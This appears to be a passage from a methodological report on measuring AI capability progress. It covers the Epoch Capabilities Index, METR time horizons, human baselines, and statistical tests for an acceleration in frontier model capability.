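On an invented benchmark with a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2, a score of 70 percent implies a capability of 2.28, and a score of 95 percent implies 2.98. An error of 2 percentage points in the score moves the first estimate by about 0.03 and the second by about 0.15 on average (0.18 if the true score is higher, 0.12 if it is lower). At the paper's pace of 0.55 units a year, that error corresponds to three weeks of progress at 70 percent and more than three months at 95 percent.

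For small errors, the relationship is approximately

error in C = error in p / (α p (1 − p))

A steep slope makes a benchmark more precise in the middle of its range but narrows its useful range. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range of capabilities.

Combining benchmarks helps because the fit minimises errors in scores, not errors in capability, so a nearly saturated benchmark has little influence on the estimate. In the invented example, the benchmark provides about 20 times as much statistical information (the inverse of the squared error in C) about a model that scores 70 percent as about one that scores 95 percent. Old, easy benchmarks can therefore stay in the index to help place older models without adding much noise to the estimates for the newest ones. But the estimate for a model that has saturated most benchmarks will depend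 mainly on the few hard ones it has not saturated.

Faulty questions make saturation worse. Suppose 4 percent of the questions in the invented benchmark have wrong answer keys, so even a perfect model would score 96 percent. A model that scores 95 percent then got almost every sound question right. Allowing for the lower ceiling raises its estimated capability from 2.98 to 3.52, a difference equal to about a year of progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark errors impose such ceilings, but their equation has no term for them.

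The simple equation also has no term for guessing. A model that knows nothing will score about 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options. If a model scores 40 percent, the equation puts its capability 0.41/α below the benchmark's difficulty. Removing the expected lucky guesses puts it 1.39/α below, which lowers the estimate by about a third of a unit on a benchmark with a slope of 3.

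New benchmarks that almost no model can solve create a different problem, because the available scores all lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.0 scores 2 percent on such a benchmark and a model with a capability of 2.2 scores 3 percent. The curve through these points reaches 50 percent at a capability of 3.87. If the second model had scored 4 percent, the curve would be steeper and reach 50 percent at 3.09. A change of one percentage point in one score therefore moves the estimated difficulty by more than a year of progress.

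For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. This matters most for a model that has just begun to do well on them, because its estimated capability could be too high until other strong models have scores on the steep part of the curve.

The uncertainty in these estimates is hard to quantify. The paper shifted a model's capability until the total error of the fit rose by 5 percent, and used the size of the shift as the error bar. This shows how tightly the data constrain each estimate, but a 5 percent rise in error doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The public index has 90% intervals. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.06, with an interval from 145.34 to 148.51. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the width of that interval equals nearly three months of progress.

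Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model to calculate the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and updates it using the data. The result is a joint distribution of all the parameters, which analysts can use to calculate the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. Separate uncertainty intervals for the two models do not give this probability.

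### Checking the estimates against other evidence

Time horizons provide a partly independent check, since METR's task suite was not among the inputs to the ECI at launch. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the AI models that had both, and kept the rest for validation. They found an R² of 0.85, where R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. The fitted relationship is

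time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes. On this curve, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or a little over 4 ECI points. This is close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI gives as a rough figure for the time of the index's launch.

Most single benchmarks predicted the time horizon less well. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten AI models, and a very high R² is easy to get from so few. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, which was too few to test. Much of the combined index's advantage may therefore be its coverage, since it estimates capability even for models that have no benchmark in common.

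An R² of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, though, because both measures rose steeply over the same period. Almost any two quantities that grow with time will correlate strongly across models from different years. A more informative test would be whether, among models released within a few months of each other, those with higher capability estimates also have longer time horizons.

The fit also has to reproduce the benchmark scores it came from. Its R² over the whole dataset is 0.86, and its predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points. Much of that R² just reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others for all models. Within benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² is 0.71, and it rises to 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per AI model therefore predicts a good deal, but it leaves out too much to replace a direct test of a particular skill.

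Ho and colleagues tested whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks distorts the estimates. They classed a benchmark as "optimised for" if at least one leading laboratory had published a score on it. They estimated capabilities separately from nine such benchmarks and ten others, choosing only benchmarks created in 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similar in difficulty. The capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that laboratories report, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced a difference as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

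This is mildly reassuring at best. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect, and whether a developer published a score is a poor indicator of whether it trained for that benchmark. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index may understate how far those models trail closed ones.

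### How much the curve decides

None of these checks can establish that a unit of capability means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and the line fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. But under the straight line, a rise from 85 to 95 percent on a benchmark represents as much progress as a rise from 50 to 60 percent, while under the logistic curve it represents three times as much.

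*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* bases its objection to the ECI on this point, but treats the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the simple ranking of AI models, so the overall picture would be much the same with a different curve. The paper's greater concern is the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness.

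If AI progress slows while new benchmarks each separate models over a narrower range of ability, scores on each new benchmark could still climb as fast as they did on earlier ones. The measurement model can in principle detect the slowdown, because narrower benchmarks have steeper slopes, but only if the curve shape it assumes for every benchmark is correct. If the shape can differ between benchmarks, the data determine the order of the models but little about the distances between their abilities.

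Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This is true only if the measurement model is correct. Claims that progress has sped up depend on this linearity because they compare gains on different parts of the scale, which were measured with different benchmarks.

### One capability or several

The equation also assumes that a single number can describe an AI model. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. The differences between actual and predicted scores, called residuals, show where the assumption fails. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues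 take this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that involve images.

Greg Burnham looked for such patterns more systematically in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between AI models. Each later component captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the main benchmarks, as one would expect if AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

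The second component was only just larger than the components Burnham found in random data of the same shape. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five AI models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

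His method may make AI models look more alike than they are, because he filled in missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models. A model with an unusual weakness on a test it never took would get an ordinary score for that test. With complete data, the first component could be somewhat smaller and the second somewhat larger.

The general component could still reflect one underlying ability or many separate ones that improve together. Burnham suggests the latter might happen because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to train each one. He regards Claudiness as slight evidence for this, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

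If one ability drives performance on all tasks, a high ECI is a reason to expect strong performance on tasks that no benchmark covers, including dangerous ones. If developers instead train each ability separately, the ECI may keep rising while a particular untested skill does not improve.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a more complete table, with scores for 4,395 open models on the same 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied reasoning and language tasks. Kearns applied factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but allows each test to have its own error. In a standard linear version with five factors, the largest factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the five together explained. It also correlated with the models' parameter counts (R² of 0.47), and Kearns concluded that it was a proxy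 for size rather than a real capability.

Kearns's preferred model lets size influence the capabilities directly and uses a logistic relationship between capabilities and scores. Its three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the explained variation, so no single capability dominates. On parts of the benchmark left out of the fit, the model predicted scores with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

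The case against a general capability is weaker than this suggests. Kearns also fitted a logistic version without the size term, and its main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the logistic curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the treatment of size. The dominant factor's correlation with size also doesn't make it a mere proxy for size, because larger models may simply be more capable, and size explained less than half of the variation in that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between parts of the benchmark fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The fitted factors can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still underlie them.

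The apparent number of capabilities depends on the curve an analyst assumes, as do the distances between models. A single number seems a reasonable summary as long as developers improve their models across many kinds of task. It becomes misleading when a developer shifts its effort towards one kind, because the number then mixes a change in emphasis with a change in general capability.

### Which benchmarks count, and how much

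If AI models had only one capability, the choice of benchmarks would affect the precision of an estimate more than its value. Because they have several, the choice also determines what the index measures. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

Suppose an AI model performs like a model of capability 2.6 on a coding benchmark and like one of 2.2 on an equally informative mathematics benchmark. Its overall estimate is about 2.4. If the publisher splits the coding benchmark into two tests, the estimate rises to about 2.47. That increase is equivalent to six weeks of progress, even though the model hasn't changed. The same thing happens less visibly when people publish many similar coding benchmarks because coding is commercially important.

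Using average scores causes a related problem, because the paper's least-squares fit treats them as equally reliable however many questions each benchmark has. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43. At a score of 50 percent, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU and 7.6 on the FrontierMath tier. Ho and colleagues suggest collecting question-level results and adapting the method to them, which would deal with both problems if enough developers and benchmark publishers released the data.

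Epoch AI reports that the ECI used 1,123 scores from 147 AI models on 39 benchmarks at its launch. It still requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. Epoch AI tries to choose benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also includes its own test results and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of developers reporting only flattering scores. It has added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which use the same scale as the general index. A mathematics score of 160 therefore means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that do not count towards the general one.

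The leading models can rank in a different order on the separate indices than on the general one. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The software engineering score may be more relevant than the general one to questions about AI systems that automate AI research.

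Anthropic has since taken the general record as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, 8 points above Astra, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Estimates like this need the most caution, because a model at the top of the scale has the fewest unsaturated benchmarks to distinguish it from other models, and too few earlier models have scored well on those benchmarks to estimate their difficulty precisely.

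## Using human performance as the reference

An ECI score shows how an AI model compares with other AI models, but not whether it could do a software engineer's job. Judging that requires knowing how people perform on the same tasks. Even a plain benchmark score is hard to interpret without human results. A model that solves 40 percent of a set of problems is doing badly if professionals solve 95 percent of them, but very well if professionals solve 10 percent.

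### Which people, and under what conditions

The right reference group depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the worry is that a model could give amateurs a specialist's abilities, the assessor needs results from both groups. If the question is whether AI could replace a laboratory's research staff, the reference should be those researchers, because an average programmer may be much slower at the same work.

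Comparing a model with a group's average can also mislead. Suppose ten experts average 60 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a model scores 65. The standard error of the experts' average is 15/√10, or about 4.7 points, so the model's 5-point lead could easily be due to chance. Even if the average were exact, about 37 percent of experts would beat the model, assuming normally distributed scores.

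Test conditions affect a human baseline as much as the choice of participants does. If participants can search the web and the model cannot, part of the gap between their scores comes from web access. If participants can use AI, the baseline will rise as AI improves. A 30-minute limit can make most professionals fail a task they would have finished in an hour. Participants paid by the hour have no financial reason to hurry, while those paid a fixed fee have a reason to hurry but also to abandon hard tasks. If the analyst then averages only the successful attempts, the result represents the people who found the task easiest.

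*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, covers many of these choices. Under it, developers state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. They also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. Reporting these details doesn't fix a weak baseline, such as one based on three unrepresentative experts, but it does help readers notice the problem.

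METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that uses human performance as its reference. Its task lengths come from timed attempts by people called baseliners, who are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR, and they average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. But they start each task without background knowledge of the project, so METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need at work. It compares baseliners to new hires or freelance contractors.

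Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The direction of any bias depends on the comparison, since these baseliners may well be faster than typical professionals but are probably slower than the people who would normally do the work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR's task lengths are up to ten times as long as experts in the particular field would need. If experts were ten times as fast as METR's baseliners, a model with a 12-hour horizon against the baseliners would have a horizon of only 1.2 hours against the experts.

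### Turning human times into a horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it. One explanation is that AI agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with individual steps.

In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. If baseliners have completed a task, METR sets its length to the geometric mean of their times. Times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours, the square root of their product. If no baseliner has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with help from an expert.

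Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. The measurement model is

p = σ(β (log h − log t))

where p is the probability that the AI model completes the task, t is the task's length for a human, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural ones.

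This equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The ECI infers difficulty from the scores of AI models, but METR bases it on human times. The horizon therefore has a natural unit, and METR can fit each AI model separately, without using other models to link the tasks. However, errors in the human times directly affect the result.

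Writing out the logistic curve gives a simpler version of the equation:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Two AI models can have the same 50% horizon and very different reliability. Here are the predicted success rates for a horizon of 12 hours with two different slopes:

| Task length for a human | Success rate with β = 0.58 | Success rate with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 92% |
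| 3 hours | 69% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 31% | 20% |

To find the horizon for some other success rate, we solve the equation for t:

p-horizon = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.58, the result is 12 × (1/4)^(1.72), or 1.1 hours. With β = 1, it is 12 × 1/4, or 3 hours. The shallower slope, β = 0.58, gives a result close to METR's March results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

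The same formula gives a 98% horizon of 53 seconds with the shallow slope and 15 minutes with the steeper one. Neither figure is reliable, because both depend on the assumed shape of the curve far from its middle. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

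Even the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. If a model improves on very long tasks but not on short ones, the curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall although the model hasn't become worse at anything.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This stops a large family from dominating the result, while still giving it more influence than a single task.

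Failures on very easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the fit. In the example above, a failure on a one-minute task is about 15 times as probable under the shallow curve as under the steep one. A few such failures can therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which tends to raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon. Other curves are less sensitive to these failures.

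To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reported that adding tasks had reduced the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the next model, Opus 4.6, was harder to measure. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. It had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

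### How noisy the human times are

METR's intervals for each model treat the task lengths as exact, even though people differ greatly in how long they take. METR measured this noise using tasks that several baseliners had completed. It assumed that each person's time was the true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length. It also checked researchers' estimates against times later recorded for people on the same tasks, and about 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length.

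A single timed attempt is therefore only somewhat better than an estimate. Averaging several attempts helps, because the spread of the average log time shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. Based on METR's figures, the geometric mean of four attempts would be within about 1.65 times the true length 80 percent of the time. But long tasks are the most expensive to time, and most of those in the January suite had only an estimate.

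The factor of 4 may also be too optimistic for the hardest tasks. METR could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had finished, and researchers may be worse at estimating the others. Repeated attempts can't reveal a bias that all the baseliners share, such as their lack of background knowledge.

Noise widens the uncertainty around the horizon and also tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose a suite contains forty tasks that really take 4 hours and ten that really take 16. With errors as large as METR found in its researchers' estimates, about four of the 4-hour tasks and five of the 16-hour tasks will have estimates of 16 hours or more. Nearly half of the tasks with estimates that long would then really take 4 hours. An AI model that solves those 4-hour tasks will seem to have a longer horizon than it does.

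The 80% horizon probably has the opposite bias. If the time estimate for a long task is too short, a model may fail the task and seem unreliable on short tasks. METR thinks these underestimates affect the 80% horizon more than overestimates for short tasks do.

METR tried two ways of working out how much the noise matters. It first capped every task length at 8 hours, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent. It then used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), in which the analyst adds extra noise to the data, observes how the result changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the result without any noise. METR created 200 noisy datasets at each level of added noise and fitted the relationship

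horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(bλ)

Here λ is the added noise (measured by its variance) as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and b is a constant that the analyst estimates. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise, so the corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by exp(−b). For the leading models, METR found a reduction of about 30 percent but could not rule out any value from 0 to 60 percent. A 12-hour horizon would therefore fall to about 8.4 hours, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 12 hours. The method extrapolates a trend beyond the data, so it is better evidence that the bias could be large than of its exact size.

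Some of the uncertainty comes from conventions. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise METR's average times by about 25 percent, because slow attempts would count for more. For example, times of 2 and 8 hours would average 5 hours instead of 4.

METR also leaves out failed attempts, since baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Suppose a third person worked on the same task for 10 hours and then gave up. If that person would eventually have succeeded, the geometric mean of the three times would be at least (2 × 8 × 10)^(1/3), or 5.4 hours. Counting the failure this way would therefore increase the task's estimated length and raise the horizon of a model that could solve the task.

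Leaving out people's failed attempts also holds people and AI to different standards. METR counts an AI model's failures against it but takes human times only from successful attempts. If half of the professionals who tried a set of 12-hour tasks failed, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed about as often as they did. The horizon doesn't include the human success rate, so an assessor comparing models with people should report that rate as well.

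### Why the trend is more secure than the level

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every AI model's horizon would be twice as long too, but the time it takes for the horizon to double would not change. Witkin's objection to the choice of baseliners is therefore a stronger argument against the claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon than against the claim that horizons have grown exponentially.

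Errors that grow with task length affect the trend, but the effect is small over a long enough range. Suppose METR had the right length for 1-minute tasks but thought 8-hour tasks took 16 hours. If the measured horizon rose from 1 minute to 16 hours, it would seem to have doubled 9.9 times, when the true number was 8.9. The real doubling time would be about 11 percent longer than the estimate.

The same error is much more serious over a shorter period. If the horizon appeared to rise from 2 to 16 hours, but only the upper figure was twice as high as it should be, the horizon would have doubled twice rather than three times, and the true doubling time would be 50 percent longer than it appeared. METR's note attributes a version of this concern to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author. A systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress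 accelerated in 2025.

Comparing the horizons of two recent models is somewhat more reliable than using either horizon alone, because both models attempted the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors. Still, METR sees little point in distinguishing a model whose horizon is 10 percent above the previous best from one 20 percent above it.

### What a horizon does not mean

A model with a 12-hour horizon would still fail many tasks shorter than 12 hours, so people cannot safely delegate all of them to it. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98 percent or more, especially when mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to detect.

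A 50 percent success rate at a given task length can be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern reduces how much a user gains by trying again. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50 percent chance, a second attempt would raise the overall success rate to 75 percent. With a pattern like GPT-5's, and a 50 percent chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, the rate would rise to only about 58 percent.

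Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI can automate. Even if people intervene half as often, each intervention may take longer because the model's failures are more complicated. To convert a horizon into a research speed-up, an analyst would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for answers, checking the results and doing the remaining work themselves.

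A task counts as long only if people can't easily divide the work among themselves. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's prototypical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that relies on vision, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Human time may not predict success on every kind of task. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need.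 A METR researcher says he still doesn't know why the two are uncorrelated.

Most of METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, with clear goals, automatic scoring, and no need to coordinate with other people or systems. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI succeeded 35 percent of the time on real research tasks that would take people four to eight hours.

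It is also unclear what the human reference would be for horizons of months or years. People usually do projects of that length together and get feedback along the way. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can complete a three-year project with regular advice from a manager, or that it can do so alone. METR's suite had no tasks that involved repeated exchanges with a person, so it provides no basis for choosing between these meanings.

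### Longer tasks and judgement in the November 2026 update

When METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026, it added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

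Longer tasks help to place an upper bound on what the strongest models can do. They don't make human times less noisy, and they may make them noisier if task lengths are mainly estimated, as they were for the longest tasks in January. With a fourfold error in either direction, a task listed as 100 hours could take 25 hours or 400.

METR needed a different kind of human reference for the judgement tasks. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

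Human working time would be a poor reference for either task, because someone can spend an hour designing a good evaluation or a bad one. The assessor has to compare quality instead, which requires people to judge the designs as well as produce some of them. Judges can disagree or prefer work that resembles their own. It would help if they scored human and AI designs together without knowing which were which. The human scores would also make the number of useful AI designs easier to interpret, because even skilled researchers may produce many evaluations that their colleagues consider useless.

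Models may do worse at this kind of work because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to it. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it is easiest to use when a computer can check the answer. Success in choosing a new research direction is difficult to define and may take months to confirm.

METR had human results for the philosophical task, so it is at least evidence that models are weaker than people there. The models' failure to design useful evaluations is harder to interpret, although it is evidence against their already being able to do this part of an AI researcher's job. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The results are also a reason not to infer good research judgement from a long time horizon on software tasks.

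### Comparing different levels of human skill

Different questions call for different groups of people, and the choice of group changes an AI model's measured time horizon. We can express this change in doublings. If specialists work ten times as fast as METR's baseliners, each task takes them a tenth as long, so the model's horizon is also a tenth as long when measured against specialists. That is a reduction of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings.

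Replacing METR's baseliners with the specialists would raise the human reference by roughly 17 ECI points, under the rule of thumb of 5 ECI points per doubling. AI models improving at 14 points a year would gain that much in about 14 months.

This calculation assumes that the specialists are ten times as fast on tasks of every length, and that what makes them faster doesn't make the tasks harder for AI. The second assumption is doubtful. If specialists are fast because they know a large project well, an AI model without that knowledge may be slower and more likely to fail. The gap between matching a contractor and matching a specialist could then be greater than 17 points.

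The differences between kinds of task are even larger. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use is 5.3 to 6.6 fewer doublings, or about 27 to 33 ECI points by the same rule, though that rule comes from METR's mostly software-based tasks and may not hold for vision. If an ECI of 150 were enough to match a contractor at software, matching one at visual computer use might take about 180. A single threshold for "contractor level" on the general index would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of these skills, and assessors would do better to estimate a separate human reference for each.

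## Fitting a reference trend and testing for a break

Comparing a model with people shows how much human work it can do, but not whether AI is improving faster than it used to. To test that, an analyst fits a trend line to the capability levels of earlier models and checks whether recent models depart from it. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can depend heavily on which models the analyst includes, when they assume the faster period began, and which years they treat as normal.

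### Two lines and one ratio

Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of every model, keep only the frontier models, and plot capability against release date. They then fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, τ:

C(t) = a + b₁t, up to τ

C(t) = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ), after τ

Here b₁ is the earlier rate of improvement and b₂ the later one. The slope ratio is b₂/b₁, so a ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed and 2 means it has doubled. The researchers estimate the breakpoint along with the slopes instead of choosing it themselves, and they count an acceleration as detected if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

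The trend includes only frontier models because companies also release models that they never meant to be their best. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, for example, is for tasks such as classification and summarisation and costs 75 percent less than its predecessor, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. If a company started to release more cheap models, a line through all its releases would flatten even if its best model were improving as fast as before.

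Keeping only record-setters biases the trend upward, because a model is more likely to set a record when its capability is overestimated. If three models are equally capable and each estimate has a typical error of 2 points, the highest estimate will be about 1.7 points too high on average. This bias barely affects the slope ratio if it stays constant over time, since it raises both lines equally. But if estimates become noisier at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks are hard enough, the bias grows and can be mistaken for faster progress.

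The filter also leaves few models, and a slope estimated from a few models over a short period is very imprecise. Its standard error is

SE(slope) = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical error in each score, t is a model's release date and t̄ is the average date. Take errors of 2 points, which is roughly what Anthropic's published intervals imply for its newest models, and a true pace of 14 points a year. Three models spread evenly over three months give a slope with a standard error of 11 points a year. By chance alone, the pace would seem to have at least doubled about one time in nine. With thirteen models spread over two years, the standard error is 0.9 points a year and a false doubling is practically impossible.

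### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. In a typical setup, 600 models appear over ten years. Their capability rises linearly until the start of 2027 and then at a multiple of the earlier rate, while the difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising as before. The researchers score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, add noise, and discard scores below 5 percent or above 95 percent. They then run the same estimation and line fitting that they use on real scores.

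When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the procedure detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, and an eightfold speed-up took about as long to detect as a doubling.

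The researchers also ran simulations in which progress never accelerated. The procedure falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of them on average, with a range of 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

An alarm from such a test is weak evidence. If an analyst gave a real acceleration a 20 percent chance beforehand, and the test never missed one, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40 percent. The figure would be 64 percent under the best conditions in the simulations, where the false alarm rate was 14 percent, and 32 percent under the worst. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

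Searching for a breakpoint probably contributes to the false alarms, because trying many dates and keeping the best fit gives random noise many chances to look like a change. With ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 percent. Tests at neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so they are far from independent, but the risk still grows with the number of dates tried. Testing again after every new release increases it further.

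An analyst could instead simulate data without an acceleration and set the threshold at the ratio that only 5 percent of runs exceed. Real accelerations would then take longer to detect. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for testing data repeatedly as it arrives.

The detection time of two to three months is also optimistic for a single company. At a rate of 600 models in ten years, 10 to 15 new ones appear in that time, but Anthropic's frontier gained only one, Mythos Preview, in the two months after Opus 4.6.

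### The break of April 2024

On real data, the procedure put the breakpoint in April 2024. Before then, frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year (about 8 ECI points), and afterwards by 0.689 (about 16). The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues applied, so by their rule they did not detect an acceleration.

That shouldn't count for much against it. If the true ratio is exactly 2 and the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, a threshold of 2 will miss half of all real doublings. An analyst who wants to detect doublings reliably needs a threshold somewhat below 2, which will produce more false alarms.

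Some outside evidence supports a change in 2024. METR's original work on time horizons found a possible shortening of the doubling time that year from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold acceleration. Ho and colleagues also extended the capability trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. They attribute this to reasoning models, which set every new record after that point.

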